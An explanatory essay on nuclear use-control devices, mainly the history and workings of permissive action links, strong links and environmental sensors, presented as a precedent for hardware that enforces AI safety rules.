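# Permissive action links and nuclear use control as precedent for hardware that enforces AI safety rules

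## What are nuclear use-control devices meant to prevent?

Nuclear use-control devices are locks, switches and sensors meant to prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon while leaving authorized use possible. Use control consists of these devices and the procedures around them. The best-known device is the permissive action link (PAL), a lock in or attached to the weapon that blocks arming or launch until someone enters the right code. The United States introduced electromechanical PALs in the early 1960s. Russia has PALs too, as Arceneaux notes in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (2023).

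Governments keep most details of nuclear use-control devices secret. One of the main public accounts of the American devices is the Department of Defense's *2020 Nuclear Matters Handbook*. Its foreword describes it as unofficial and refers readers to the department's directives for definitive guidance. The pages on use control cover purposes and general principles but not designs.

### The always/never demand

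The handbook requires that a US nuclear weapon always detonate on its intended target when the President authorizes it, and never detonate in any other environment or for any other reason. Insiders call this the always/never rule. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) applies it to the whole network that carries a President's orders. Operators must be able to carry out a launch order in any conditions, and no weapon may launch or detonate by accident or without presidential authority.

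A weapon can therefore fail in two opposite ways:

| | The weapon works | The weapon does not work |
|---|---|---|
| Properly ordered | Intended result | Failure of "always" |
| Not properly ordered | Failure of "never" | Intended result |

The "always" half comes from deterrence. A threat to retaliate discourages an attack only if the attacker believes that the weapons will work, even after a surprise strike. Time is also short. The Congressional Research Service puts the flight time of a long-range missile from Russia at around 30 minutes, and some analysts estimate that the President would have less than ten of those minutes to decide. Any check between the decision and the launch takes up some of the remaining time. The blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan, who wrote that the military commands "have been asked to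 do the impossible". Sagan credits the phrase "always/never dilemma" to another political scientist, Peter Feaver.

The two demands conflict because most ways of stopping a false order also add an obstacle for a genuine one. For illustration, suppose that a single check wrongly blocks 1 in 100 genuine orders and wrongly passes 1 in 10 unauthorized attempts, and that checks fail independently. If an order must pass three such checks, only 1 in 1,000 unauthorized attempts succeeds (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But only about 97 in 100 genuine orders get through (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99), so genuine orders fail about three times as often as with one check. A planner who cannot accept that might instead use two checks and require an order to pass only one of them. Genuine orders then fail only once in 10,000 times, but unauthorized attempts succeed 19 times in 100, nearly twice as often as with one check.

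Real arsenals show both patterns. Arceneaux writes that a government can let lower-level commanders fire without waiting for the capital, which speeds up the response to an attack but removes layers of authorization. It can instead keep tight central oversight, which slows the response and leaves the arsenal more exposed to an attack that kills the leadership. Elliott (2005), in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, finds the same trade-off in deciding where to keep unlock codes. If one command centre holds them all, its destruction could make the whole stockpile useless, but moving them further down the chain of command makes misuse more likely.

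Better engineering can ease the conflict, because a lock that jams less often can block fewer genuine orders without letting through more false ones. But even a good lock is one more part that can break, which is a drawback for a military that expects to have only minutes to act.

### Who the devices are meant to stop

A thief may have the weapon but lacks the code, and probably lacks the missile or aircraft that normally carries it. Guards and fences are the main defence against theft, and a lock matters once they have failed. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter in a safety manual, says only that PALs and similar devices "delay" a deliberate unauthorized act. Its definition of use control as a whole is slightly stronger, covering measures that "prevent or delay" unauthorized use. Delay is still useful because it gives security forces time to get the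 weapon back.

An ally that hosts American weapons could use one much more easily than a thief could, because it has trained crews and suitable aircraft nearby. Under the 1996 manual, an American custodial unit holds the weapons in NATO countries and hands them to the allied unit only after a valid order has arrived through both NATO and US channels. If the ally takes a weapon without waiting for that order, a PAL keeps it unusable. According to Elliott, the first reason for putting PALs on missiles was to stop an ally, not an enemy, from using them.

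Use-control devices are also meant to stop a rogue officer, who has legitimate access and knows the procedures. Arceneaux distinguishes a commander who deliberately goes around the chain of command from a loyal one who is about to lose a position and fires without asking because enemy troops would otherwise capture the weapons. Screening for disloyalty would probably not catch the loyal commander, whose reason to fire arises only in battle.

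The last case is a crew that acts in good faith on a false order. Drawing on the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, Elliott describes how disloyal launch officers could send orders made to look like the President's. A crew can guard against this by checking each order against secret codes. If the crew also lacks the enabling code, which physically unlocks the weapon or launch system, the forger needs that code as well as a convincing order.

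American use control is not meant to stop the President from ordering a nuclear launch. According to the Congressional Research Service, the President needs no one's agreement to give the order, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule it.

### Accidents and misuse

US officials divide nuclear weapon protection into safety, security and use control, which they collectively call surety. Safety mainly concerns accidents such as crashes, fires and lightning strikes. Security keeps unauthorized people away from the weapon. Use control deals with someone who has gotten past security, or who has authorized access but intends to misuse the weapon. A device built for one of these purposes may do little for another.

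In January 1966, a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with a tanker aircraft while refuelling over Palomares, Spain. By Elliott's account, the conventional explosive in two of the bombs went off when they hit the ground and scattered plutonium over a farming village, though there was no nuclear explosion. Clean-up crews removed more than 1,400 tons of contaminated soil. A coded lock could not have prevented this, because nobody had tried to arm the bombs. Elliott argues that an explosive less sensitive to shock and fire would have made the accident far less severe. Such an explosive would not, however, stop a thief who had the code.

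The strong link, a switch that blocks arming energy until it receives a specific signal, is meant to prevent accidental arming rather than deliberate misuse. Engineers choose a signal that lightning or static electricity will almost never produce by chance, and the Department of Defense handbook puts the odds of accidental activation from a natural source at far less than one in a million. That figure does not measure resistance to deliberate attack, because a person might look up the signal pattern.

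The published numbers reflect this difference. For safety, the handbook limits the chance that a weapon detonates before it receives the signals that enable it to one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million for each accident. The US military also has a measure for "always". According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), it tests for the probability that crews will receive a valid order and take every step needed to commit a weapon. The handbook's pages on use control contain no such figure for deliberate misuse. One would be hard to calculate because a human attacker looks for the weakest point, whereas accidents happen more or less at random.

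Official documents do not fully separate safety from use control. The handbook's definition of weapon system safety includes unauthorized actions, US Air Force doctrine mentions PALs in a passage on safety, and the 1996 manual calls use control and safety "inseparable". This is partly justified because some components serve both purposes. An environmental sensing device (ESD) lets a weapon arm only after it has undergone the physical conditions of its intended delivery, such as the acceleration of a missile launch. The device protects against a warhead arming in a truck crash and makes it harder for a thief without a missile to arm the weapon.

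### From the order to the weapon

An order to fire a land-based missile goes through roughly these stages:

1. The President decides, normally after an emergency conference with military leaders, and identifies himself or herself to officers at the Pentagon. The Congressional Research Service reports that the President does this with personal codes, reportedly printed on a card. The codes show who is speaking and unlock nothing.
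2. The order goes to the Pentagon and to US Strategic Command, which directs the nuclear forces. An authorization message, known in the military as an Emergency Action Message, then goes out. Cortino and Murphy describe a centre at Strategic Command's headquarters that sends such messages to missile silos, bombers and submarines.
3. Two officers in a launch control centre receive the message and check that it is genuine. For this they use a sealed authenticator, a code in a sealed container, which they keep in a safe. As Elliott describes it, the safe opens only with both officers' keys.
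4. The crew enters an enabling code, which the Department of Defense handbook says must come from outside. It can arrive in the same message as the order, but it has a different function. The order tells the crew to launch, and the code makes launching physically possible.
5. Both officers turn their keys. This is the two-person rule at work: no one may be alone with a critical component or able to operate it alone. A second launch centre normally has to join in as well.
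6. Inside the warhead, two strong links still block the arming energy. One opens only on a signal that expresses human intent. The weapon does not store this signal, so a person has to supply it.
7. After launch, a sensor registers the motions of the flight. If they match the expected path, the sensing system supplies the signal for the other strong link, and the warhead can detonate.

The arrangements differ by type of weapon. Bomber crews need an outside code for a circuit that prepares their weapons for arming, and on some aircraft they can also unlock a bomb's PAL from the cockpit. For submarines, the public sources conflict. Elliott wrote in 2005 that a submarine's crew could in theory conspire to launch its missiles, because they did not strictly need an outside code. The 2020 handbook states that submarine crews do need one. The handbook is the better guide to current practice because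 it is more recent and comes from the department that operates the submarines.

### Locks on warheads and codes on missiles

The Department of Defense handbook defines a PAL as a device "included in or attached to a nuclear weapon system" that prevents "arming and/or launching" until someone enters "a prescribed, discrete code or combination". Under this definition, a PAL may also include equipment and cabling outside the weapon that activate components within it.

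This wording is broad, because a "weapon system" can include the missile or aircraft that delivers the warhead, and "and/or launching" could cover a lock that is not part of the warhead. Popular accounts therefore use "PAL" for almost any nuclear code. The Department of Defense manual of 1996, however, lists PALs as features of the warhead, along with devices that disable the warhead on command or when someone tampers with it. It lists two other coded systems separately, as features of the weapon system. The Code Enable System controls the circuits that prepare bombs and cruise missiles for arming, and the Positive Enable System requires a code before an intercontinental missile can launch. The department's 2020 handbook keeps the same separation and calls the second group "system coded control".

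A lock inside a nuclear warhead stays with the warhead if someone steals it. A coded control on a missile or aircraft can stop a crew from launching or releasing the weapon, but anyone who removes the warhead leaves that control behind, and the warhead then has only whatever protection is built into it.

Outsiders often cannot tell how much use control a weapon has. Elliott compiled a list of the US stockpile from published sources and could name a PAL type for every bomb and cruise missile on it, but listed the type as "unknown" for every warhead carried by a long-range ballistic missile. Elliott still calls the launch codes of the land-based Minuteman missile PAL codes, while noting that they do not fit any known PAL category. According to the handbook, not every weapon system has every use-control feature. The claim that American nuclear weapons "have PALs" may therefore be true of a bomb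 in Europe but doubtful for a warhead on a submarine.

Researchers who want AI chips or robots to enforce safety rules cite these devices because few other precedents exist. For more than sixty years, engineers have built hardware into nuclear weapons to stop the people who physically hold them from using them without someone else's permission.

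## Why did the United States put coded locks on its nuclear weapons?

The first American atomic bombs needed no lock because the government stored their fissile material separately, in removable capsules, and a bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion without its capsule. Stevens (2001) explains in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* that the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, kept the capsules at storage sites on military bases. Before anyone could use the bombs, the President had to order the commission's chairman to release the capsules to the armed forces. In practice, civilian control was weak, because the custodian of the capsules was a fairly junior civil servant living as a guest on a base that the military guarded.

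Stevens was a safety engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for most of the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, and saw this system end. From 1957 the United States stockpiled weapons with the nuclear material sealed inside and batteries that lasted for years without attention. Engineers called such designs "wooden bombs" because crews could treat them almost like a piece of wood. Crews no longer had to fetch and insert a capsule, but every weapon now contained everything it needed to explode. Stevens writes that one could no longer clearly tell a peacetime weapon from a wartime one.

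Separate storage had protected against both accidents and misuse. Sealed weapons depended on guards and procedures to prevent misuse. In January 1958 an Air Force study group reviewed the warhead for the first American long-range missiles and concluded that a person who knew its circuits could deliberately set it off. The group had reached the same conclusion about every other warhead it had examined.

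### An early proposal for locks

Later that year Fred Iklé, a researcher at RAND, then an Air Force think tank, proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and making more use of environmental sensing devices, in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958). He later explained, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Nuclear Explosion*, that deterrence can ward off a deliberate attack but cannot prevent an accident or dissuade a madman, and that in those years a single airman sometimes had access to a weapon.

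Engineers at the weapons laboratories knew of Iklé's work, and according to Stevens, a research group at the Livermore laboratory worked partly with him. But his RAND study did not lead directly to the first locks. Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos laboratory was the physicist most responsible for those, and Garwin (2015) reports in *Harold M. Agnew* that Agnew first learned of the study in 2012.

### The sentry on the runway

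In early 1960 the United States began sending nuclear weapons to Europe in larger numbers, including some for allied aircraft to carry. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters, toured NATO bases that November and December with Agnew as its scientific adviser.

Agnew described the visit in a 2005 interview for the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project. Allied planes stood on the runway carrying American bombs, ready to leave within five minutes. The only American guarding four of the planes was a soldier of eighteen or nineteen with a rifle. Agnew asked what the soldier would do if the four pilots came out and got into their planes, and decided that the arrangement was "ridiculous". Garwin adds that the sentry's job was to prevent a takeoff by shooting.

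The story of the sentry comes from Agnew's memory, in an interview 45 years later. Garwin, a friend of Agnew's, drew on the same interview. Stevens, who worked from documents and conversations with other participants, does not mention the sentry, but confirms the tour and writes that the committee came home highly critical of the arrangements for keeping the weapons in American custody.

Earlier in 1960, Sandia engineers Leon Smith and Don Cotter had told Agnew about a switch that their colleague Don Wilkes had invented to prevent accidents. Soldiers put demolition charges in place by hand, so there is no flight for a sensor to detect. Wilkes's switch responded instead to a series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. After the tour, Agnew realized that the safety switch would also be a lock if only authorized people knew the right series. He wrote a long report, which Norris Bradbury,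 the director of Los Alamos, forwarded. The laboratory's memo of January 1961 proposed a coded receiver in each weapon.

Agnew and Cotter then demonstrated a rough prototype to the Joint Committee. By Agnew's account, it did not work, and the green light came on when the red one should have. The two men changed their commentary to fit the lights and did not tell the committee.

### Kennedy stops the shipments

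John F. Kennedy became President that same January. The *NSAM List*, an index of his national security memoranda, includes an April 6 memorandum on securing nuclear weapons in NATO Europe against unauthorized use. The problem was partly legal, because the Atomic Energy Act barred the government from handing nuclear weapons over to allies in peacetime. An American bomb under a German plane, with one American beside it, was at best barely in American custody. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, Kennedy wondered whether control of these weapons "actually conformed to law". He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until there were plans to fit locks.

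Three official committees studied the question between the spring of 1961 and the following winter. Stevens reports that some recommended no hardware because they thought guards and procedures were enough. But in a joint report of October 1961, which the National Security Archive (2022) obtained and published, the weapons laboratories recommended both coded controls and a two-person rule. On August 31, during a crisis over Berlin, Kennedy had already asked for urgent measures to strengthen control of the NATO weapons, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*.

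### What the military disliked

Agnew remembered the armed forces as "tremendously opposed". Officers saw the lock as a sign that Washington did not trust them, and they feared that the code might never arrive in a war.

The first complaint helped change the device's name. Stevens writes that Sandia called it the "prescribed action link", but the armed services insisted on "permissive" during the studies of 1961 and 1962. Garwin remembers the original word as "preventive". The new name suggested a device that lets a crew act, though the lock itself stayed the same.

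Agnew's answer to the second complaint was that a crew was not supposed to act without an order, so waiting for a code was no different from waiting for someone to say "go". Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, made a similar argument in a memo of May 29, 1962, which Kennedy attached to the eventual order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). Wiesner thought that commanders should be able to send the lock's code wherever they could send a "go code", and that where they could send neither, they had no control over the weapons anyway. This is convincing if the order and the code are sent together, but if they are sent separately, a crew may receive a genuine order without the code and be unable to use the weapon.

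Some also worried that hardware built in a hurry would make the weapons less reliable. Wiesner replied that the equipment was simple and that it was "now generally agreed" that it would not, but he cited no test results in the memo. Stevens records that the batteries and chargers used to operate the locks later developed reliability problems, and that two Sandia engineers had to go and help troops who were struggling with them.

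Wiesner reassured officers who feared losing their independence that commanders at any level could hold the code. If necessary, Washington could release it to the American officer guarding the weapons, which would restore exactly the readiness and control that existed before. This made the lock much easier to accept, but it also meant that the protection it provided would depend on the choices of the people in charge of the code.

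### Locks in exchange for dispersal

Some officers saw an advantage in the device. Agnew recalled that John D. Stevenson, an Air Force major general, liked it because it would let him disperse his weapons and not worry that somebody would use one without orders. Otherwise he had to keep the weapons under lock and key in a few places, where an enemy could destroy them together.

Stevenson is the only military supporter Agnew named, so it is hard to tell how many officers this argument persuaded. But Kennedy's halt on shipments gave all of them a reason to accept locks, since allied forces would get no more weapons until plans for locks existed. At the May 1 *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962), officials said that Kennedy had recently decided to resume the shipments. The order to buy the locks came five weeks later.

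The allies also needed persuading. Garwin writes that colleagues in the Department of Defense urged Agnew to become scientific adviser to NATO's supreme commander in Paris to overcome opposition there to the locks. Agnew held the post from 1961 to 1964.

### Memorandum 160

Kennedy signed Memorandum 160 on June 6, 1962. Wiesner's attached memo lists four things that a lock might be meant to do, each technically harder than the one before:

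1. Stop a single mentally ill person from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of US control.
3. Stop American or allied troops from using weapons without authority during a crisis or in battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seizes it by force.

Wiesner thought existing safeguards already met the first aim at least in part. He expected the available locks to provide "probably decisive" further protection against a disturbed individual and to "certainly deter" unauthorized use by troops. They could not fully achieve the fourth aim, which would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. He set aside the legal question as outside the review's scope.

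The Atomic Energy Commission priced five versions of the programme:

| Option | Weapons to receive locks | Estimated completion | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter missile warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| II | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British delivery systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
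| III | All weapons for allied forces | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| IV | The allies' weapons and US forces' NATO weapons, except those on US systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
| V | All of these, plus weapons on US systems in Britain and for carrier aircraft in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

The cheapest option would have dealt with the planes that had alarmed Agnew. Option III would have covered every weapon assigned to an ally, and so the whole custody problem. Kennedy chose Option V, which cost more than twice as much as Option III. The extra $13.2 million was for locks on weapons in American hands, so Kennedy evidently wanted to control American troops in Europe as well as restrain allies.

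Even Option V included no lock for the Davy Crockett, a very small battlefield weapon, because its size and possible position near the front made it "a particularly difficult problem". A weapon near the front is also among the easiest to capture. The plan relied on simple combination locks for some other weapons until something better was ready, and Kennedy ordered urgent research into more advanced devices.

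### What it cost and when it was finished

Neither of the two figures given for the cost of the locks, $23 million and $140 million, is a record of actual spending. The lower one comes from a common account in which the work was complete by September 1962. It is close to the White House estimate of $23.4 million, and Stevens also mentions an extra appropriation of $23 million, but these are sums that officials planned for and requested. Garwin, who worked on the locks with Wiesner, gives the higher figure, based on $20,000 for each of 7,000 weapons in Europe. He was writing more than fifty years later and may have had in mind a larger stockpile than the one in the 1962 estimate.

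The September date is almost certainly wrong. It falls only three months after Kennedy's order and nearly two years before the estimated completion date. In March 1963 the government was still trying to speed up the work, and the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) would have been pointless if the programme had already been finished. Stevens writes that the first kits reached Air Force units guarding missiles only about seven months after the money became available, but full deployment took far longer than anyone planned in 1962.

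### Why the locks were adopted

Iklé made the case for locks in 1958, but the government did not order them for almost four years. The danger of accidents and madmen changed little in that time. But by 1962 Sandia had a working switch, and American bombs were mounted on allied planes under an arrangement that was possibly illegal. The legal doubt gave Congress a reason to press for locks. The Joint Committee had exclusive jurisdiction over both military and civil nuclear energy, and Garwin credits one of its leaders, Chet Holifield, with arranging the meeting where Agnew proposed the idea to Wiesner.

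Kennedy could order locks for the entire European stockpile without negotiating a treaty because the US government designed, built and owned every weapon in it. Allies who wanted the weapons had to accept the locks. Putting the same locks on American forces' weapons probably made this easier, since no ally could complain of being singled out.

The armed forces would probably not have acted without a presidential order, since some official studies found no need for a device. An order alone might not have been enough if the military had gained nothing from the locks. Memorandum 160 applied only to weapons for NATO commands, not to the bombers and long-range missiles based in the United States. No ally had access to those weapons, and the military did not need locks to get permission to deploy them.

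## How does a permissive action link work?

The clearest public description of a PAL predates the device and comes from the January 1961 Los Alamos memo that proposed it. The memo describes two parts joined by a cable. One is a connector that people can easily reach, for instance on the weapon's protective cover or near an access door. The other is a decoder inside the weapon, "in a relatively inaccessible location".

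The decoder operates a switch in the arming circuits, the wiring that prepares a weapon to detonate. The switch is normally open, so no current can pass. To close it, the crew plugs a controller into the connector and enters the code. The controller sends the code down the cable as an electrical signal, and the decoder closes the switch only if the signal matches the code it has been set to accept. The memo also called for a resettable code, so that a used or leaked code would not stay valid for the life of the weapon.

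The 1996 Department of Defense manual fits this outline. It describes the coded inputs as ones that "enable prearming circuitry", the circuits for the steps before arming. The lock's parts have changed a great deal since 1961, but it apparently still does the same job at much the same point.

The original switch only recognized a pattern of pulses and involved no encryption. Stevens calls the pulses "a code but not in a cryptographic sense". The demonstration set, with its controller and batteries, weighed about 25 pounds, and Sandia staff carried it as hand luggage on flights to briefings in Washington.

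### What the right code does

Entering the right code closes one gap in the arming circuits but does not arm the weapon, because the safety devices described earlier, the strong links and environmental sensors, keep other gaps open. Sandia has always insisted on separating the PAL from those devices. According to Stevens, the two share no working parts in the weapon, and different departments at the laboratory designed them.

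Safety switches and PALs are separate because they need to close at different times. A safety switch should close as late as possible, after the crew has irrevocably committed the weapon to its target, because an accident can happen at any moment before then. A PAL should unlock as soon as practical after a proper order arrives, because the crew needs time to get the weapon ready. A single switch doing both jobs would close either too early to guard against accidents or too late for the crew to prepare the weapon.

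Once a crew has unlocked a PAL, the weapon is without its protection until someone locks it again. This matters most when the crew has to unlock the PAL early. The first electromechanical model, Category A, worked only on the ground, so soldiers had to enter the code before they could commit the missile to its target. B-1 bomber crews could not operate a PAL from the cockpit, and the PALs on their weapons were reportedly already unlocked when an alert bomber took off. After that, a separate coded control on the aircraft had to stop the crew from releasing the weapons without an order.

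### From combination locks to Category F

The best public evidence on the different models is the US Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks*, a short declassified list that calls PALs "electro-mechanical supplements to the administrative controls" on nuclear weapons. An archive catalogue dates the list to 1975, but it is probably from 1977 or later, because it mentions the Department of Energy, which was created that year.

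The table's figures come from this list where available and otherwise from later unofficial summaries. The list omits Categories C and F, so those two rows come entirely from the summaries.

| Type | Code | Means of entry | Limit on wrong tries | Changing codes and extra codes | Disabling the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 5 digits | By hand, on the lock | None reported | Two people can each hold part of the combination | None reported |
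| Category A | One 4-digit code | Portable controller, on the ground | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Category B | One 4-digit code | Controller in the cockpit | On later models | Crews can check the code, change it and relock the weapon | None reported |
| Category C | 6 digits | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Possibly, after too many wrong tries |
| Category D | Six 6-digit codes, any of which unlocks the weapon | Portable or cockpit controller | Yes | Group codes and training codes | By code, or after too many wrong tries |
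| Category F | 12 digits | Probably as for D | Yes | Probably as for D | As for D |

Later summaries disagree with the government list on several points. Some give the mechanical locks three or four digits and Category A five. *The Prehistory of Public Key Cryptography*, by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, agrees with the list that the mechanical locks had five digits, but counts them as the first PALs, whereas the list puts them under a separate heading. This difference affects counts of weapons with PALs. Bellovin's *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004) reports that half of all PALs in 1981 were still mechanical, but under the government's definition those weapons had no PAL.

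Category C may be a later version of B rather than a separate model, and most references leave it out. The usual lists also skip E and stop at F, but Kristensen, who follows nuclear arsenals for the Federation of American Scientists, says the W84 cruise missile warhead had a "PAL G," which he calls the most advanced. The United States retired the W84 in 2006 and 2007. Any capabilities that Category G added to those of Category F are not public.

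Newer PAL models did not replace older ones uniformly across the stockpile. The list gives Category B to the original B61 bomb and Category D to two later versions, but TWZ's *Get To Know America’s Long Serving B61 Family Of Nuclear Bombs* reports that the B61-1, which came between them, had no PAL. Don Wilkes had designed the coded switch with demolition charges in mind, but the list shows mechanical locks on demolition charges and some artillery shells.

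The largest change came with Category D, which let one weapon accept several codes. Suppose that every Lance missile in Europe accepts one shared code and that each battalion's missiles also accept a code of their own. Commanders can then unlock a single battalion's missiles, or all of them with one short message. A training code gives a realistic response in an exercise but leaves the weapon locked, so crews can practise without handling a live code. Another code can disable the weapon if troops are about to lose it.

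### The odds of guessing a code

Someone who has the weapon and a controller, but no code, can try to guess. If a code has *n* digits, there are 10ⁿ possibilities. If the code is random and the guesser never repeats a try, the chance of finding it within *k* tries is:

*k* / 10ⁿ

The government has not published how many tries any PAL allows or how long each one takes. For illustration, the figures below assume five seconds per try and, in the last column, a limit of ten tries.

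| Code length | Possible codes | Time to try every code, with no limit | Chance of success in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 10,000 | 14 hours | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 digits | 100,000 | 6 days | 1 in 10,000 |
| 6 digits | 1 million | 58 days | 1 in 100,000 |
| 12 digits | 1 trillion | 158,000 years | 1 in 100 billion |

A four-digit code is weak if the lock allows unlimited tries. At one try every five seconds, a thief would need about seven hours on average to find the code, and at most about 14. If the lock allows only ten tries, the thief has a one in a thousand chance of finding it, however long the weapon stays missing. Without a limit, the code would need eight digits to give at least that much protection for a single day, which is time for 17,280 tries.

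Lockout, which blocks further codes after a set number of wrong ones, also makes guessing speed irrelevant. A machine that could enter 1,000 codes per second would get through every six-digit code in about 17 minutes. With a limit of ten tries, it would be no more likely to find the right code than a person turning knobs by hand.

Some useful features of PALs make guessing easier, and lockout helps to make up for this by limiting the number of tries. Category D accepts any of six codes, so ten tries at a six-digit code have about a 1 in 17,000 chance of success, instead of 1 in 100,000. Dividing a code between two custodians also makes guessing easier, because each already knows part of it, so a safe split requires both a long code and a limit on tries. A custodian who knows two digits of a four-digit code has only 100 possibilities left and can try them all in about eight minutes at five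 seconds each. A limit of ten tries still leaves that custodian a 1 in 10 chance. With the same limit, a custodian who knows six digits of a twelve-digit code has a 1 in 100,000 chance.

Lockout weakens the "always" side of nuclear control because it can disable a weapon that a crew is authorized to use. Bellovin writes that in recent models, too many wrong codes permanently disable the weapon, which then has to go back to the factory. A crew that mistypes once can try again, but a crew with the wrong code sheet will fail every time and could disable a weapon it has a genuine order to use. Anyone who can reach the controller could do the same on purpose. A military that fears theft more than sabotage can accept this risk because lockout can also disable a stolen weapon.

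Published summaries differ on how drastic the response is in the older models. Some describe a Category C device as only refusing further codes, while others describe it as disabling the bomb. The difference matters because technicians can presumably clear a lockout much more easily than they can rebuild a warhead.

These odds apply only to someone who enters codes through the connector. A person who can bypass the decoder does not need a code, so neither a longer code nor a stricter limit on attempts helps. The weapon's construction has to prevent bypass.

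### What is known about the cryptography

There is little evidence that PALs are cryptographic devices, though popular accounts often describe them that way. Little of that evidence concerns what happens inside the weapon. Don Cotter, who had helped to demonstrate the first prototype, wrote in 1987 that the coded switch and its controller used "cryptological techniques", but did not say which ones. A newer system for managing the codes, fully in use since November 2001, reportedly includes a cryptographic processor inside the weapons.

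Bellovin has studied the question longer than almost anyone outside the government. Bellovin has never held a security clearance, and worked from published books, technical reports and documents released under the Freedom of Information Act. The 2004 slides keep what these sources support apart from conjecture:

| | What the slides treat as known | What they offer as hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The first PALs were electromechanical, and the newest uses a microprocessor | Which part of the weapon the lock controls, and how |
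| Codes | Recent codes have 6 or 12 digits, and different codes unlock, test or rekey the device | Whether the code also serves as a key that decrypts something inside the weapon |
| Storage | Air bases hold PAL codes in encrypted form | Whether a launch order carries the key that decrypts them |
| Public-key cryptography | Engineers built a prototype PAL that used it in the late 1980s, but nobody deployed it | Whether the need to authenticate PAL codes led to the invention of digital signatures |

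The encrypted storage of codes is the strongest evidence of cryptography in permissive action links. But that encryption protects a code before anyone enters it, and we can't infer from it how the decoder works, since the combination to a simple mechanical lock could also be stored in encrypted form.

Public-key cryptography uses a pair of related keys, one public and one secret. It lets strangers exchange secret messages and lets a sender sign a message so that others can check the signature but not forge it. Bellovin found no sign that any deployed PAL uses public-key cryptography and considers it improbable, because no known public-key system is secure with keys as short as 6 or 12 digits.

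The short length of PAL codes is strong evidence against public-key encryption but does not rule out other kinds. A twelve-digit code is long enough for a lock that allows only a few tries, but far too short if an attacker can test guesses on a separate computer, where no lockout applies. At a million guesses per second, that computer would try all trillion codes in under 12 days. Public-key systems have to withstand this kind of search because an attacker can test guesses against the public key. A PAL might reveal nothing comparable, in which case a short secret key could be enough.

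The evidence connecting PALs to public-key cryptography comes mainly from former officials. At a 1993 gathering honouring Gus Simmons, a Sandia mathematician who had worked on use control, the retired cryptographer Jim Frazer said that Kennedy's Memorandum 160 was the basis for the National Security Agency's invention of public-key cryptography in the 1960s. Simmons agreed. Bobby Inman, a former director of the agency, had also claimed that it was about a decade ahead of the academics who published the idea in 1976. But Inman offered no evidence for this, according to Bellovin, whose lecture is reported in CSL's *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography*.

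When the Kennedy Library released most of the memorandum, Bellovin found nothing in it about public-key cryptography. The closest thing was a sentence in Wiesner's attached memo predicting that locks would "certainly deter" unauthorized use by troops. Bellovin wondered whether this had set the agency thinking about digital signatures, which stop a sender from later denying having sent a message. But the sentence does not mention signatures or messages, and a lock can deter people simply by making the attempt look hopeless. The sentence sits between the two longest passages that censors removed, so the full text might answer his question. Two officials' recollections make some connection plausible, but they concern what PALs inspired at the agency, not what engineers put into the weapons.

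Bellovin ends his slides by admitting, "I still don't know anything definite on how PALs work". *Permissive Action Links, Nuclear Weapons, and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2006) again gives a documented history of the locks but only speculation about how they work.

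## How do sensors and strong links decide whether a weapon may arm?

Engineers have to design environmental sensing devices and strong links around conditions that occur in every genuine use of the weapon and almost never at any other time, because these devices, unlike a PAL, do not rely on a secret code.

### Sensing a missile's flight

The warhead of a long-range missile accelerates hard while the engines burn, coasts in free fall above the atmosphere, then slows violently as it re-enters the air. A sensing device can be designed to complete an arming circuit only after it registers all three stages in order. A warhead that falls off a truck would not complete the circuit, because its brief free fall and sharp impact do not follow a long acceleration.

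The sensor hinders a thief who takes only the warhead, but not someone who also steals the missile or a crew that launches without a valid order, because the sensor then detects a real flight. It can check, in a limited sense, what is happening to the weapon, but not who ordered the launch.

The first American devices sensed only the launch. Stevens, the warhead's project engineer, writes that they were a response to an Air Force study group's warning in January 1958 that a knowledgeable person could set off the warhead. The group proposed to rely on guards, but Bob Peurifoy, Stevens's supervisor at Sandia, wanted hardware and added a pair of switches operated by changes in speed. Peurifoy meant them to close during re-entry, but an Army officer objected that they might interfere with the Army's own equipment at the most critical moment. The missile programme was in a great hurry after the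 Soviet Union launched Sputnik, so the engineers avoided the argument by turning the switches around to respond to the launch. The switches still protected the warhead during storage and handling but provided no further check once the missile had taken off.

Although the warning concerned sabotage, Sandia mainly wanted to protect the warhead from mistakes by friendly troops. John Foster, director of the Livermore laboratory, had watched a technician at a military site probe a warhead's connector with an electrical meter, apparently without permission. Some at Sandia called the sensors "goofproofers", and Air Force officers replied, according to the National Security Archive, that they had no "goof off" personnel.

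From 1959 Sandia ran a programme to add such sensors to every warhead bound for Europe. It chose one sensor model for most of these warheads, and the sensor's piston had to be accurate to 20 millionths of an inch. Stevens describes the clean room, which Willis Whitfield of Sandia invented, as a lasting by-product of the manufacturing effort.

### The Goldsboro accident

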